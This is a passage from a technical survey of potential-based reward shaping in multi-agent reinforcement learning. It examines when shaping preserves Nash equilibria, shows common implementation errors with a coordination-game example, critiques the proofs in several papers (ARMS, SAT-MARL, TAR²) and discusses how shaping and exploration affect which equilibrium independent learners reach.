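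This freedom is useful for assigning credit within a team. *MARS-RA* (2026) turns scores for the agents' contributions into potentials and multiplies the resulting shaping reward by an adjustable weight. A constant weight does not change the equilibria, because multiplying F by a number is the same as multiplying the potential by it. However, the scores change during training, so *MARS-RA* needs a version of the theorem for time-dependent potentials.

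### Replacing the reward while keeping the order of outcomes

*ARMS* also aims to keep the equilibria unchanged, but it replaces the original reward with one that a neural network learns instead of adding a shaping reward. Its invariance theorem compares trajectories, which are records of the states and actions in a run of play. Two reward functions are "total-order equivalent" if they rank every pair of trajectories by return in the same way. The theorem fixes the policies of all agents except i, so that agent i faces a single-agent problem, and assumes that this problem is deterministic. Two equivalent rewards then give agent i the same best policies. *ARMS* concludes that the two games have the same Nash equilibria if the equivalence holds for every agent and for all policies of the others.

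In a deterministic problem, each policy produces one trajectory, and the best policy produces the highest-ranked one. This argument requires both the environment and the other agents' policies to be deterministic. *ARMS* allows stochastic policies in its general set-up, but its proof treats the other agents' actions as deterministic. If another agent randomises, agent i has to weigh several possible trajectories against one another, and their ranking alone is not enough to do this.

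The corollary in *ARMS* holds for deterministic joint policies but not for the full set of Nash equilibria, as the coordination game shows. Its environment is deterministic, and its payoffs are 10 for matching, 9 for the safe branch and −10 for mismatching. Changing the safe payoff from 9 to −1 preserves the order of the payoffs and the two coordinated equilibria. But agent 1 can get an expected payoff of at least 0 by going to s2 and choosing whichever action agent 2 is more likely to play. That is better than −1, so every equilibrium on the safe branch disappears. Tewolde's theorem gives the general reason, since a change that preserves the order of payoffs need not be affine. Randomness causes no such problem for potential-based shaping, which subtracts the same amount from the return of every trajectory from the same start.

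The reward that *ARMS* trains also falls short of exact equivalence. The theorem concerns all complete trajectories, but the network learns to rank only pairs of 16-step segments sampled from past play. In most experiments, the environment provides the accumulated reward only every 20 steps, so some segments contain no reward to rank them by. At each step, the network receives only one agent's local observation and action, and all agents share the same network. The training loss encourages the network to match the original order but does not guarantee that it will. *ARMS* acknowledges this gap and describes the theorem as the motivation for the design.

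The experiments do show faster learning. They use a path-finding task in which agents on a grid repeatedly receive new goals and earn a small reward for each way-point they reach. With 16 agents, a 20-step delay and independent learners, agents trained with *ARMS* collected 2,156 units of the original reward by the end of training, compared with 1,307 for agents with a hand-designed potential and 1,213 for agents without shaping. With little exploration, though, the *ARMS* agents almost never reached their goals. Each team completed between 0.002 and 0.010 goals per step, or at most about three per 256-step episode. Many agents moved back and forth over the same way-points. With much more exploration, teams of 32 agents completed about 0.12 goals per step, while smaller teams stayed below 0.05.

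This failure does not show that the learned reward changed the equilibria. Moving back and forth also earns the original reward on about half of the steps, so the original game may already have a stable outcome of this kind. Testing this would require measuring how much each agent could gain by deviating from the final joint policies, under both the original and the learned reward. The *ARMS* experiments measure reward, completed goals and collisions, but not these gains.

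## Checking that a shaping reward meets the conditions

The invariance proof assumes that shaping rewards cancel over an episode, and a small coding error can stop them from cancelling. A designer can detect most such errors by logging the sum of each agent's shaping rewards in every episode, discounted with the γ that agent learns with. This sum should be −Φ(s₀) for every episode that starts in s₀, whatever the agents did. If it differs between episodes with the same start, the shaping reward favours some behaviours over others, and the equilibria may change. The conditions below are in the order a designer would check them.

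### A potential of zero at the end of an episode

When an episode ends in state s_N after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) from the invariance proof is left over unless Φ(s_N) is zero. The agents can influence this term because their actions affect where the episode ends. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) shows the effect on a single agent that chooses between two final states. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first has a value of 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ > 10/99.

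Grześ's next example is the coordination game, with each episode ending on arrival at s4, s5 or s6 and a large potential on s5, which the agents reach if they mismatch. Suppose this potential is 25, all others are 0 and γ = 1. Mismatching is then worth −10 + 25 = 15, compared with 10 for matching and 9 for the safe branch. None of the original equilibria remains. If the agents match, either can gain 5 by switching its action. If agent 1 takes the safe branch, it could get at least 12.5 by going to s2 instead and choosing the action that agent 2 is less likely to play.

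Smaller potentials also change the game if the final deduction is left out. The table includes the value of 15 that Devlin and Kudenko gave to s4 in their helpful potential and to s5 in their deliberately bad one, and leaves out the final deduction in both cases. It also omits the constant −Φ(s1), which is the same on every route.

| Potential remaining at the end | Match | Mismatch | Safe branch | Agent 1 prefers s2 if its partner matches with probability |
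|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | −10 | 9 | above 0.95 |
| 15 at s4 | 25 | −10 | 9 | above 0.54 |
| 15 at s5 | 10 | 5 | 9 | above 0.80 |
| 25 at s5 | 10 | 15 | 9 | any |

The mistake in the second row is probably the most dangerous in practice, because it looks like success. The agents coordinate more often because the payoff for coordinating is now 25, but the designer wrongly concludes that shaping has helped them select the better equilibrium.

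Devlin and Kudenko do not state the condition that the potential Φ must be zero at final states. Lu and colleagues include it in their definition of a shaping reward. Grześ complains that they don't justify it, but one line of their proof does use it. A final state must have value zero in both the original and the shaped game. Its value in the shaped game is V − Φ, where V is its value in the original game, so Φ must be zero there too.

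Omitting the shaping reward on the last move, as Grześ once proposed, doesn't remove the leftover term but changes it to γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_{N−1}). With a potential of 10 at s2 and 0 at s1 and s3, agent 1 would receive 10 for entering s2 and never have it deducted, so the threshold would fall to 0.45. The correct implementation sets Φ(s_N) to zero and still applies F on the last move, which deducts Φ(s_{N−1}).

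A nonzero potential in the final states is harmless if γ = 1 and every final state has the same potential C, because every episode then gains C and the ranking of policies does not change. With γ < 1 the gain is γᴺC, which rewards the agents for finishing early if C is positive and for delaying if C is negative, unless all episodes have the same length.

When a time limit ends an episode, say after 50 steps, Grześ counts whichever state the agents are in as final for that episode. That state's potential must then be zero, although the same state keeps its usual potential in episodes that continue. Some learners instead treat a time limit as an interruption and add an estimate of the reward that would have followed. For them the last state should keep its potential, because their estimate of the shaped value already has that potential subtracted. The logged shaping total is then γᴺΦ(s_N) −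 Φ(s₀), and its variation with the final state is not a fault.

Grześ also shows that the leftover term can be useful in R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, assigning the highest possible value to any unfamiliar state. Its planned routes end at the first unfamiliar state they reach. If those states have a potential of zero, shaping has no effect on the plan, however informative the other potentials are. Grześ proves that giving them non-negative potentials preserves the optimism R-max relies on, and these potentials can steer it towards the more promising unfamiliar states.

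### The same discount in shaping and learning

Some implementations leave γ out of the shaping reward and pay Φ(s') − Φ(s), while the agents still discount later rewards. This reward splits into two parts:

Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s').

The part in square brackets is the correct shaping reward. The rest is a bonus for arriving in, or staying in, a state with a high potential. If the potential is zero at the end, the bonuses add up to

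(1 − γ) Σ γᵏ⁻¹Φ(s_k), summing from k = 1.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.95 is in a state with a potential of 10, where it can either wait or end the episode and collect a reward r. With the correct shaping reward, the agent receives −0.5 for each step it waits, which comes to a discounted total of −10 if it waits forever. The shaping reward for leaving is also −10, so the agent leaves whenever r is positive. If γ is left out of the shaping reward, the agent receives 0 for waiting and still receives −10 for leaving, so it waits forever unless r is greater than 10.

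Agents cannot wait in the coordination game, but the shaping reward left over from using the wrong discount still depends on their route. With Devlin and Kudenko's helpful potential (5 at s1, 10 at s2 and 15 at s4), the leftover is about 1.2 if the agents match, 0.5 if they mismatch and 0 on the safe branch. This assumes that they learn with γ = 0.95 and receive the game's reward when they reach s4, s5 or s6. Going to s2 is then worthwhile for agent 1 if its partner matches at least 89% of the time, instead of 95%. If the designer multiplies the potential by ten, going to s2 and tossing a coin there is worth slightly more than the safe branch, so the safe equilibrium disappears. With the correct discount, the threshold stays at 95% however much the potential is scaled.

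*SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) trains agents with this mismatch in a simulated factory. Up to eight agents carry items around a 5 × 5 grid of machines, and each item needs several processing tasks. The basic reward is 1 for each finished task and −0.1 for each step. Other schemes add penalties for colliding, leaving the marked paths, using the wrong machine or ignoring an emergency signal. The shaping reward always uses γ = 1, but the learners use γ = 0.95 in three of the four scenarios. The paper acknowledges that the theorem requires the two values to match. It defends the choice by pointing to the fourth scenario, where both values are 1 and agents end in a state of zero potential, and concludes that the practical effect is "negligible (at least in our case)". It adds that deep Q-learning has no proven optimality guarantee anyway.

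Neither reason is convincing. The fourth scenario has six agents and emergency signals, while the others have four or eight agents and no such signals, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the discount. The learner has no guarantee of solving the game, but that is a separate problem and does not justify giving it a different game.

A larger departure from the theorem is that *SAT-MARL* has no original reward. The agents receive only the changes in a potential that counts finished tasks, steps and violations. These counts start at zero, so if the shaping met every condition, every episode would return zero and every joint policy would be an equilibrium. In the first three scenarios, the agents have something to optimise only because the conditions do not hold. The description of the fourth scenario implies a return of zero for every complete episode, yet the agents still learned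 to finish their items. Perhaps their estimates for earlier steps never came to reflect the final deduction, but Ritz and colleagues do not discuss this.

Their experiments provide some evidence about how to design rewards, but none about whether equilibria are preserved. With eight agents, imposing all the penalties from the start reduced violations but slowed the team down. Phasing the penalties in during training brought violations nearly as low and let the team finish faster, in some cases as fast as with no penalties. In the emergency scenario, agents with all the penalties from the start obeyed the signal but failed to finish within 50 steps, while agents with phased penalties obeyed it and finished in time.

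### No dependence on the action about to be taken

Designers sometimes know which action is good without knowing which states are good. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the potential depend on the action as well as the state, a technique known as potential-based advice. If the agent takes action a in state s and then a' in s', it receives

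F(s, a, s', a') = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a).

The shaping rewards from state s and action a onwards add up to −Φ(s, a), so the agent learns Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a) instead of Q(s, a). The amount subtracted differs between actions.

Suppose agent 1 in the coordination game has a reliable partner, so going to s2 is worth 10 and the safe branch 9. The designer advises going to s2 by giving that action a potential of 5. The agent then learns a value of 5 for going to s2 and 9 for the safe branch, so if it picks the action with the higher learned value, it takes the safe branch, against the advice. To correct this, the agent adds each action's potential back to its learned value when choosing, which restores 10 and 9. Early in training, when the learned values are near zero, the corrected values mostly reflect the advice, which is how the advice guides exploration. The action a' in the formula must also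 be the one whose value the learning update uses. For a Q-learner, this is the action with the highest corrected value in s', even if the agent explores and takes another.

The proof by Wiewiora and colleagues concerns one agent. It extends to several agents if the other agents' policies are fixed, because each agent then faces a single-agent problem and the corrected choice rule leaves its best responses unchanged. Agents that all use the correction therefore have the same equilibria as before. It is reasonable to expect advice to be safe when agents learn at the same time, but the proof does not cover that case. The choice rule, not the reward, preserves the equilibria. Shaping shifts each agent's returns by an amount that depends on its first action, so equilibria computed from the shaped returns can differ from the original ones.

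Advice about joint actions is harder still. A designer might give a potential of 5 to "both agents play a at s2". An independent learner sees only its own action, so the amount it should add back for playing a is 5 times the probability that its partner also plays a. This probability changes as the partner learns.

### Observations, histories and hidden states

A potential does not have to be a function of the current state alone. Let x_t be any number that is settled before the agents act at step t. It may come from an agent's observation, from the history of past observations and actions, or from a simulator's full state that no agent can see. The shaping rewards γx_{t+1} − x_t add up to −x₀ if x is zero at the end and the designer subtracts the same number on leaving each step as they added on arriving at it. The agents' policies cannot affect x₀, so an agent gains exactly as much from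 switching policy as it did without shaping.

The argument also holds when an agent partway through an episode does not know the true state. Shaping lowers its expected future return by its expectation of x_t, which is the same for every action it could take next. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* relies on the same cancellation under partial observability. Its potential depends on a second input, l, as well as the state, and cancels because both terms of the shaping reward use the same l. If l changed between the agent entering a state and leaving it, part of the potential would not cancel.

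A designer can compute potentials from the full state during training, even if the agents will later act only on local observations. The exception is when an agent's policy takes its past rewards as input. A shaping reward that depends on the hidden state then gives the agent information about that state, which lets it use policies that were not available in the original game. This can change the equilibria, and the agent loses the information when the designer removes the shaping reward.

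Allowing potentials to depend on histories has a less obvious consequence. Suppose that the designer pays an arbitrary bonus b_t at each step, and define

x_t = (b₀ + γb₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹b_{t−1}) / γᵗ, with x₀ = 0.

Then γx_{t+1} − x_t = b_t. Any bonus can therefore be written as a difference of potentials, even one that an agent could collect forever by going in circles. The guarantee that shaping preserves the equilibria comes entirely from requiring x to be zero at the end, which makes the agent give back everything it has collected, after discounting. Showing only that a reward can be written as a difference of potentials does not show that it preserves the equilibria.

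Some useful bonuses can be converted so that they don't change the optimal policies. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for intrinsic-motivation rewards, which encourage an agent to explore for exploration's sake, by putting them into a potential-based form. In two small single-agent tasks, DoorKey and Cliff Walking, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could speed up training.

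A bonus based on another agent's reward can change the equilibria. Garrido-Merchán contrasts state potentials with a scheme that rewards agent 1 for agent 2's success in a prisoner's dilemma. With the usual payoffs, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. If agent 1 also receives agent 2's payoff, it earns more by cooperating, whether agent 2 cooperates (6 rather than 5) or defects (5 rather than 2). Agent 1 then always cooperates and agent 2 still defects, so agent 1's original payoff at the new equilibrium is 0. In a team with a common payoff, the same bonus would only double each agent's reward and leave the equilibria unchanged.

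### Reward redistribution in TAR²

When a team receives one reward at the end of a long episode, it is hard to tell which agent's actions mattered, or when. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) presents TAR², a method that trains a model to divide this reward among steps and agents. The model gives each step a fraction of the team reward R, then divides that fraction among the agents. The fractions for the steps add up to 1, as do the agents' shares of each step. Each agent receives its portions in addition to the original reward. The paper claims that this is equivalent to potential-based shaping and therefore preserves the optimal policies. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) repeat the claim for a revised model in *TAR²*.

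The 2024 proof sets γ = 1, so it does not cover learners that discount. It defines an agent's potential at step t as R times the agent's accumulated weight through that step. This makes the redistributed reward a difference of potentials, but as with the arbitrary bonus above, that is not enough. At the end of the episode, agent i's potential is c_iR, where c_i is its share of the whole reward, and this is generally not zero. The potential also depends on the action the agent is about to take, because that action affects the current step's weight. It depends on R too, which is unknown until the episode ends, so even its starting value varies with the agents' later actions. The added reward therefore does not cancel over the episode, and agent i receives a total of (1 + c_i)R.

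If c_i varied between episodes, the equilibria could change. In the coordination game, a model that assigns credit by contribution might split the reward equally when the agents meet at s2 and give all of it to agent 1 on the safe branch, where agent 2's actions have no effect.

| Outcome | Team reward | Agent 1's share | Agent 1's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 10 | 1/2 | 15 |
| Mismatch | −10 | 1/2 | −15 |
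| Safe branch | 9 | 1 | 18 |

Agent 1 now prefers the safe branch even if its partner always matches, so both coordinated equilibria disappear. These shares satisfy every constraint on the weights, but they violate the condition in *ARMS* that a replacement reward should rank all outcomes as the original did. The totals over both agents, 30, −30 and 27, preserve the original order, but TAR² is meant to train each agent on its own reward. The example refutes the general claim, though a trained model may not produce such shares.

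The paper's second theoretical claim is that redistribution leaves the direction of each agent's policy gradient unchanged. The argument is that the redistributed part of agent i's reward is c_iR, with c_i between 0 and 1, so only the size of the gradient changes. This would follow if c_i were constant, but in the example it differs between the two branches. With a partner that always matches, shifting probability from the safe branch to s2 changes the expected team reward at a rate of 10 − 9 = 1, but changes agent 1's redistributed part at a rate of 5 − 9 = −4. Adding the original reward back gives −4 + 1 = −3, so agent 1's gradient still points the opposite way from the team's.

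The error in the proof does not undermine the experiments, because they measure learning speed, and a reward can change the game and still be a good training signal. In a simulated battle where five marines fight six, TAR² did better than two other redistribution methods and a single reward at the end, but not as well as the environment's own step-by-step reward. The 2025 paper reports faster learning than two competing methods in similar battles and in simulated football.

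At γ = 1, the equilibria would be preserved if each agent's share of the whole reward were the same in every episode, because its total would then be a fixed positive multiple of R. IRCR, one of the 2024 paper's baselines, meets this condition. It divides R by the number of steps and gives every agent that amount at each step, so each agent collects exactly R. Without discounting, a designer can spread a team's reward over time in this way without changing the game, but dividing it among the agents according to their contributions could change the equilibria.

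## How shaping changes which equilibrium independent learners reach

If agents choose actions by differences in value, a potential can affect what they learn only while their value estimates are still wrong. For Q-learners, adding a shaping reward with a fixed potential is the same as starting the agent's table of estimates at different values.

### A shaping reward as a starting table

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves this for a single agent. A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state. When it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s', it computes the error

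δ = r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over the actions a' available in s', and adds αδ to Q(s, a), where α is the learning rate. With shaping, the error becomes

δ = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a).

Now write Q'(s, a) for Q(s, a) + Φ(s). The potential is the same for every action in a state, so it can move inside the maximum, and the shaped error turns into

δ = r + γ max Q'(s', a') − Q'(s, a).

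This is the ordinary update applied to Q'. A shaped learner whose estimates start at Q₀ therefore makes exactly the same changes as an unshaped learner whose estimates start at Q₀ + Φ, provided that both have the same experiences. (Final states need a potential of zero here too, because a Q-learner expects nothing after the end of an episode.)

If the two learners choose actions by the differences between their estimates, every sequence of experiences is equally likely for both, because adding Φ(s) to every estimate in state s doesn't change those differences. Wiewiora calls such action-selection rules "advantage-based" and notes that nearly all the rules in common use qualify. These include the greedy rule, which picks the action with the highest estimate; the ε-greedy rule, which does the same except for a fraction ε of random choices; and Boltzmann softmax, which makes an action exponentially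 more likely as its estimate rises.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence "unrealistically strict", since the theorem assumes a fixed sequence of samples. That seems too harsh for tabular learners, because the action rule keeps the sequence the same for the shaped and initialized learners. The criticism is fairer for neural networks. The algebra still works if a fixed Φ(s) is added to the network's output, but training the network to output Φ at the start is different, because later updates for one state also change the values of others.

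Devlin and Kudenko extend the proof to several independent learners by recording every agent's action and reward in each experience. Each agent's update is unchanged, so the induction holds for each agent. A team with shaping is therefore as likely to reach any given outcome as an unshaped team whose tables start at the potentials. A simple way to test an implementation is to run both teams with the same random seed and check that their actions are identical, apart from differences caused by rounding errors.

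For a single agent, the initial value estimates affect how long learning takes. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that an agent searching for a goal can take time exponential in the number of states and actions if its estimates start too low, while optimistic estimates reduce this to polynomial time in a deterministic environment. A potential can therefore slow learning greatly, even though it doesn't change the optimal policy. Even an accurate potential doesn't help by itself. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the true optimal values as the potential in a 25 × 25 grid, which gives optimal actions a shaped value of zero and all other actions negative values. An agent whose estimates start at zero can't tell an untried action from an optimal one, so it has to try them all. If its estimates start slightly below zero, it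 can recognize an optimal action the first time it tries one.

A single Q-learner that keeps sampling every action, with suitably decaying learning rates, ends up with the same best return wherever it starts. That guarantee assumes a fixed environment, which, as Garrido-Merchán stresses, an independent learner has only while the other agents' policies are frozen. When all the agents are learning, agent 1's early choices determine which states agent 2 practises in, and agent 2 may have changed its policy by the time agent 1's estimates are right. Shaping just one agent can be enough to change the joint policy they learn. Devlin and Kudenko cite earlier work by Babes and Littman in which a shaped agent led an unshaped partner to a joint policy with a higher average reward.

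### The first updates in the coordination game

Devlin and Kudenko's two potentials for the coordination game differ only in whether the value 15 is at s4 (the helpful potential) or s5 (the misleading one). Both are equal across the actions of a state, so all the initial choices are ties, as they are without shaping.

The difference appears in the first updates, which the table below shows for α = 0.5 and γ = 1, with all shaped estimates starting at zero. The entries are values of Q', so they include the potential. The agents collect their payoff when they leave s4, s5 or s6, where their actions have no effect, and the table combines those last actions into one.

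| Estimate | No shaping | Helpful potential | Misleading potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 goes to s2 | 0 → 0 | 5 → 7.5 | 5 → 7.5 |
| Agent 1 takes the safe branch | 0 → 0 | 5 → 2.5 | 5 → 2.5 |
| Action played at s2, if the agents match | 0 → 0 | 10 → 12.5 | 10 → 5 |
| Action played at s2, if they mismatch | 0 → 0 | 10 → 5 | 10 → 12.5 |
| Value of s4 (payoff 10) | 0 → 5 | 15 → 12.5 | 0 → 5 |
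| Value of s5 (payoff −10) | 0 → −5 | 0 → −5 | 15 → 2.5 |

Both potentials attract agent 1 to s2 equally strongly. What the agents learn once they are there is quite different.

With the helpful potential, if the agents match on their first visit, each then values the action it played at 12.5 and the other at 10, so both repeat it. The value of s4 is still too high because part of the shaping bonus has not yet been cancelled. This excess halves on every visit, from 5 to 2.5 to 1.25, and the corrections then spread back to s2 and s1. Agent 1's estimate for going to s2 climbs to about 11.6 and then settles towards 10. It never again falls below the 9 available from the safe branch, so agent 1 has no reason to switch while the rest of the bonus is cancelled.

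If the agents mismatch first, both lower their estimates for the actions they played, both switch, and they mismatch again. Without exploration, they could repeat this for some time. But with shaping, s4 already has a value of 15 before either agent has reached it. If one agent explores on the third visit and they match, its estimate for that action rises from 2.5 to 8.75 and its partner's rises from 5 to 10. Both now prefer the action they matched on. Without shaping, s4 still has a value of zero at the first match at s2, so the match affects the estimate for the action played just as a worthless outcome would.

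With the misleading potential, a first mismatch rewards both agents for what they did. If neither explores, they go on mismatching and collect −10 each time, while agent 1's estimate for going to s2 runs as follows:

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's estimate after leaving s1 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 | 8.75 | 5.9 | 3.1 |

The agents lose the bonus again at s5 starting in the first episode, when the value of s5 drops from 15 to 2.5. This drop affects the estimates at s2 in the second episode but doesn't lower agent 1's estimate at s1 until the fourth. By the end of the sixth, agent 1 values going to s2 less than the safe branch, which it hasn't tried and which still has its initial value of 5. Agent 1 then tries the safe branch, returns to s2 once, where the agents' actions mismatch again, and takes the safe branch from the ninth episode on.

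But if the agents match on their first visit, the misleading potential does them no harm in this example. Both lower their value estimates for the action they played and switch to the other one, so they match again and then keep playing that action. If agent 1 deviates after four matches, the agents mismatch once more and then return to matching.

The value of s5 falls from 15 to below zero in two visits when α = 0.5, but takes 92 visits when α = 0.01. During those 92 visits, a single exploratory slip makes mismatching look good again, so a lucky start is much less likely to last at the lower learning rate. A potential's effect therefore depends on how quickly the agents learn and how much they explore, as well as on the numbers the designer assigns to the states.

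### The 2011 experiment

Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of ε-greedy Q-learners on this game with γ = 1. They ran each condition 100 times, with 100,000 episodes (300,000 action choices) per run, and recorded what the agents did in the most recent 100 episodes. The agents' behaviour had stabilised by episode 30,000 in every run.

| Condition | Final behaviour | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | Coordinated in 72% of runs, safe branch in the rest | Settled after about 29,000 episodes |
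| Helpful potential | Coordinated in 100% | Above 72% after only 2,000 episodes |
| Misleading potential | Coordinated in 0%, safe branch instead | Settled after about 10,000 episodes |
| Bonuses that don't cancel | Persistent mismatching | Not reported |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance, since the standard error on 72% is about 4.5 percentage points with 100 runs. The misleading potential appears to reward mismatching, but agents trained with it never settled on mismatching, which is not an equilibrium with or without shaping. They took the safe branch instead. This fits the trace above, where the temporary reward for mismatching lasts just long enough for the agents to learn a low value for s2.

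It's harder to tell how much of the effect would carry over to other learners, because the paper gives neither the learning rate nor the value of ε. Runs that take 10,000 episodes or more to settle suggest small updates or slowly fading exploration, and in that setting a misleading bonus would last for many visits. In a later version of the experiment, with a lower safe payoff and a learning rate of 0.5, *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, 2013) found that the misleading potential did better than the helpful one.

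Devlin and Kudenko also do not mention the deduction of 15 on the last move, so their code may have left it out. If it did, the 100% would partly reflect a better payoff for matching. The omission would explain the drop to 0% less easily, because it would have reduced the loss from mismatching and made going to s2 less risky. The drop under the misleading potential is therefore better evidence that shaping affects equilibrium selection.

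The control with bonuses that don't cancel confirms that a reward outside the potential-based form can create a bad equilibrium, which is a narrower conclusion than the paper draws from it. These agents received bonuses of 5, 10 and 30 on entering s1, s2 and s5, and never had to give them back. Leaving out the 5, which every route collects, matching is worth 10 + 10 = 20, mismatching 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, and the safe branch 9. Mismatching is therefore an equilibrium, and the agents learned it.

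However, the control differs from the misleading potential in two ways, because its reward at s5 is both permanent and twice as large. If the agents had kept bonuses of 5, 10 and 15, mismatching would have been worth 15 and matching still 20. An agent would always want to match its partner, and going to s2 would be worth at least 17.5 whatever the partner did. Coordination would have been the only deterministic outcome left. The agents learned to take the safe branch when these values were used as a potential, but the same values would have favoured coordination as permanent bonuses. A cleaner comparison would use 5, 10 and 30 in both conditions, once as a potential with the proper deduction at the end and once as bonuses that the agents keep.

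### Whether independent learners settle on an equilibrium

Devlin and Kudenko state in their introduction that the final joint policy "will still be a Nash Equilibrium of the original system". This claim is stronger than their theorem, which concerns the set of equilibria. They say in the proof that convergence depends on the learning algorithm. For convergence they rely on Claus and Boutilier's theorem, which doesn't cover a game with six states.

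The paper's experiment may contain a counterexample. Safe play is an equilibrium only if agent 2 would randomise at s2, and a Q-learner whose exploration has faded randomises only if its two estimates tie. The paper records only the route the agents took, so it doesn't show how much agent 2 was still exploring. If agent 2 explored at least one time in ten, the safe branch was agent 1's best response. If it explored less, the pair had settled on policies that were not a Nash equilibrium.

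Agent 1 stays on the safe branch because its estimates for s2 are out of date. In the trace with the misleading potential, the greedy agents leave s2 after seven mismatches, with their best estimates there at about −4.5, and nothing corrects those estimates while they stay away. Suppose agent 1's estimate of the safe branch has since reached 9. Exploration would have to take it back to s2, and the agents would have to match there nine times in a row, before it preferred s2 again. For the first match, one of them would also have to choose an action other than the one it rates highest.

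How likely that is depends on the exploration schedule. In Devlin's later runs, ε started at 0.3 and shrank by 1% per episode. Agent 1 can then expect to make 0.3/0.01 = 30 random first moves in its whole training, however long that lasts, and only about half of them go against its current preference. Most of those moves come early, so fewer than nine visits may remain by the time the agents have learned to avoid s2. Devlin and Kudenko mention that shaping could affect agents by "trapping them in a sub-optimal point of equilibrium", but the trap need not be an equilibrium.

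This situation is better described as a conjectural equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can given its beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. Its beliefs about actions it never takes can still be wrong. Agent 1 correctly believes that the safe branch is worth 9, but it also believes that s2 has negative value and never finds out that this is false.

Wellman and Hu (1998), in *Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiagent Learning*, studied agents that trade with one another, one of which learned a model of how the others would respond to it. The system reliably reached a conjectural equilibrium, but the result was highly sensitive to that agent's initial belief, and the agent sometimes did worse than if it had never tried to model the others. Devlin and Kudenko take this as a reason to expect shaping to affect the outcome, since a potential acts as an initial belief. This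 is only an analogy, because Wellman and Hu's learning agent was not a Q-learner, but Devlin and Kudenko's own experiment supports their expectation.

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no uncoupled learning process, of the smooth and deterministic kind it considers, can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium in general, even when the game has only one. A process is uncoupled if the way an agent adjusts its strategy does not depend on the other agents' payoffs, though it may depend on the agent's own payoffs and on what everyone is currently doing. Independent learners meet this condition because they don't know the other agents' payoffs.

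One of their examples has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, all three choose each action half of the time. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Change player 3's payoffs slightly, so that in the new equilibrium player 1 plays its first action 51% of the time and the others remain at 50%.
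2. A process that always finds the equilibrium must leave player 1 at rest there.
3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, and it can't react to player 3's payoffs, so it must also be at rest at 51% in the original game.
4. The same holds for the other players and for other small deviations. Near the original equilibrium, no player corrects its own deviation.

Without such a correction, the equilibrium is unstable. The matrix that describes how small deviations grow has only zeros on its diagonal, so the growth rates add up to zero and can't all be negative.

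This theorem does not explain the trouble in the coordination game, because the players share a common payoff. Every two-player game with a common payoff is a potential game, and Hart and Mas-Colell list two-player potential games among the families in which some uncoupled processes converge. Their *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* also shows that, in repeated games, random experimentation and a memory of the last two rounds are enough to reach a pure equilibrium almost surely, if there is one. Convergence can therefore be guaranteed for some independent learners, but it has to be proved for the particular learner and class of games. Devlin and Kudenko have no such proof for ε-greedy Q-learners in stochastic games.

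Some learners never converge. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies actor-critic learners, which keep a policy (the actor) and separate value estimates (the critic). One game is a two-state version of matching pennies. Agent 1 wins by matching in one state and by mismatching in the other, and it switches the state whenever it plays heads. Without exploration, the policies follow closed cycles when only immediate rewards count, and become chaotic at a discount factor of 0.95. Adding a moderate reward for randomness made the policies converge to an even mixture from all ten starting points tested.

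### Basins of attraction and exploration

For Q-learners, an outcome's basin of attraction is a set of initial tables of estimates, not just initial policies. The three initial tables in the coordination game (all zeros, the helpful potential and the misleading one) give the agents the same initial policy because every choice is a tie, but the teams reach different outcomes. Learning is partly random, so the boundaries between basins are blurred. In the 2011 experiment, teams that started from zeros coordinated 72% of the time and otherwise settled on the safe branch, so that start lay in the blurred region. The two potentials moved the start well to either side of that region.

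Geng and colleagues show how exploration changes the basins of attraction in a prisoner's dilemma with two states. In the good state, mutual cooperation gives each agent 4, a lone defector gets 5 and its partner −1, and mutual defection gives both nothing. Any defection moves the agents to a bad state, where they get nothing and have a 5% chance per step of returning to the good state. With a discount factor of 0.9, mutual cooperation can be stable because a defector gives up a long run of future rewards, but mutual defection can be stable too.

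Their agents receive an extra reward for randomising, with a strength η. Let z be an agent's preference for one action over another, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and D the difference between the values of the two actions. In suitable units of time, the preference changes at the rate

dz/dt = D − ηz.

The second term pulls every preference back towards zero. An initial preference z(0) contributes only e^(−ηt)z(0) at time t, so its effect fades over a period of about 1/η. Without exploration this decay doesn't happen, and an early advantage can stay in the agents' preferences permanently.

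| Exploration strength η | Outcome at a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Cooperation from about half of the starting policies, defection from the rest |
| 1.5 | Cooperation from every starting policy in which both actions have some probability |
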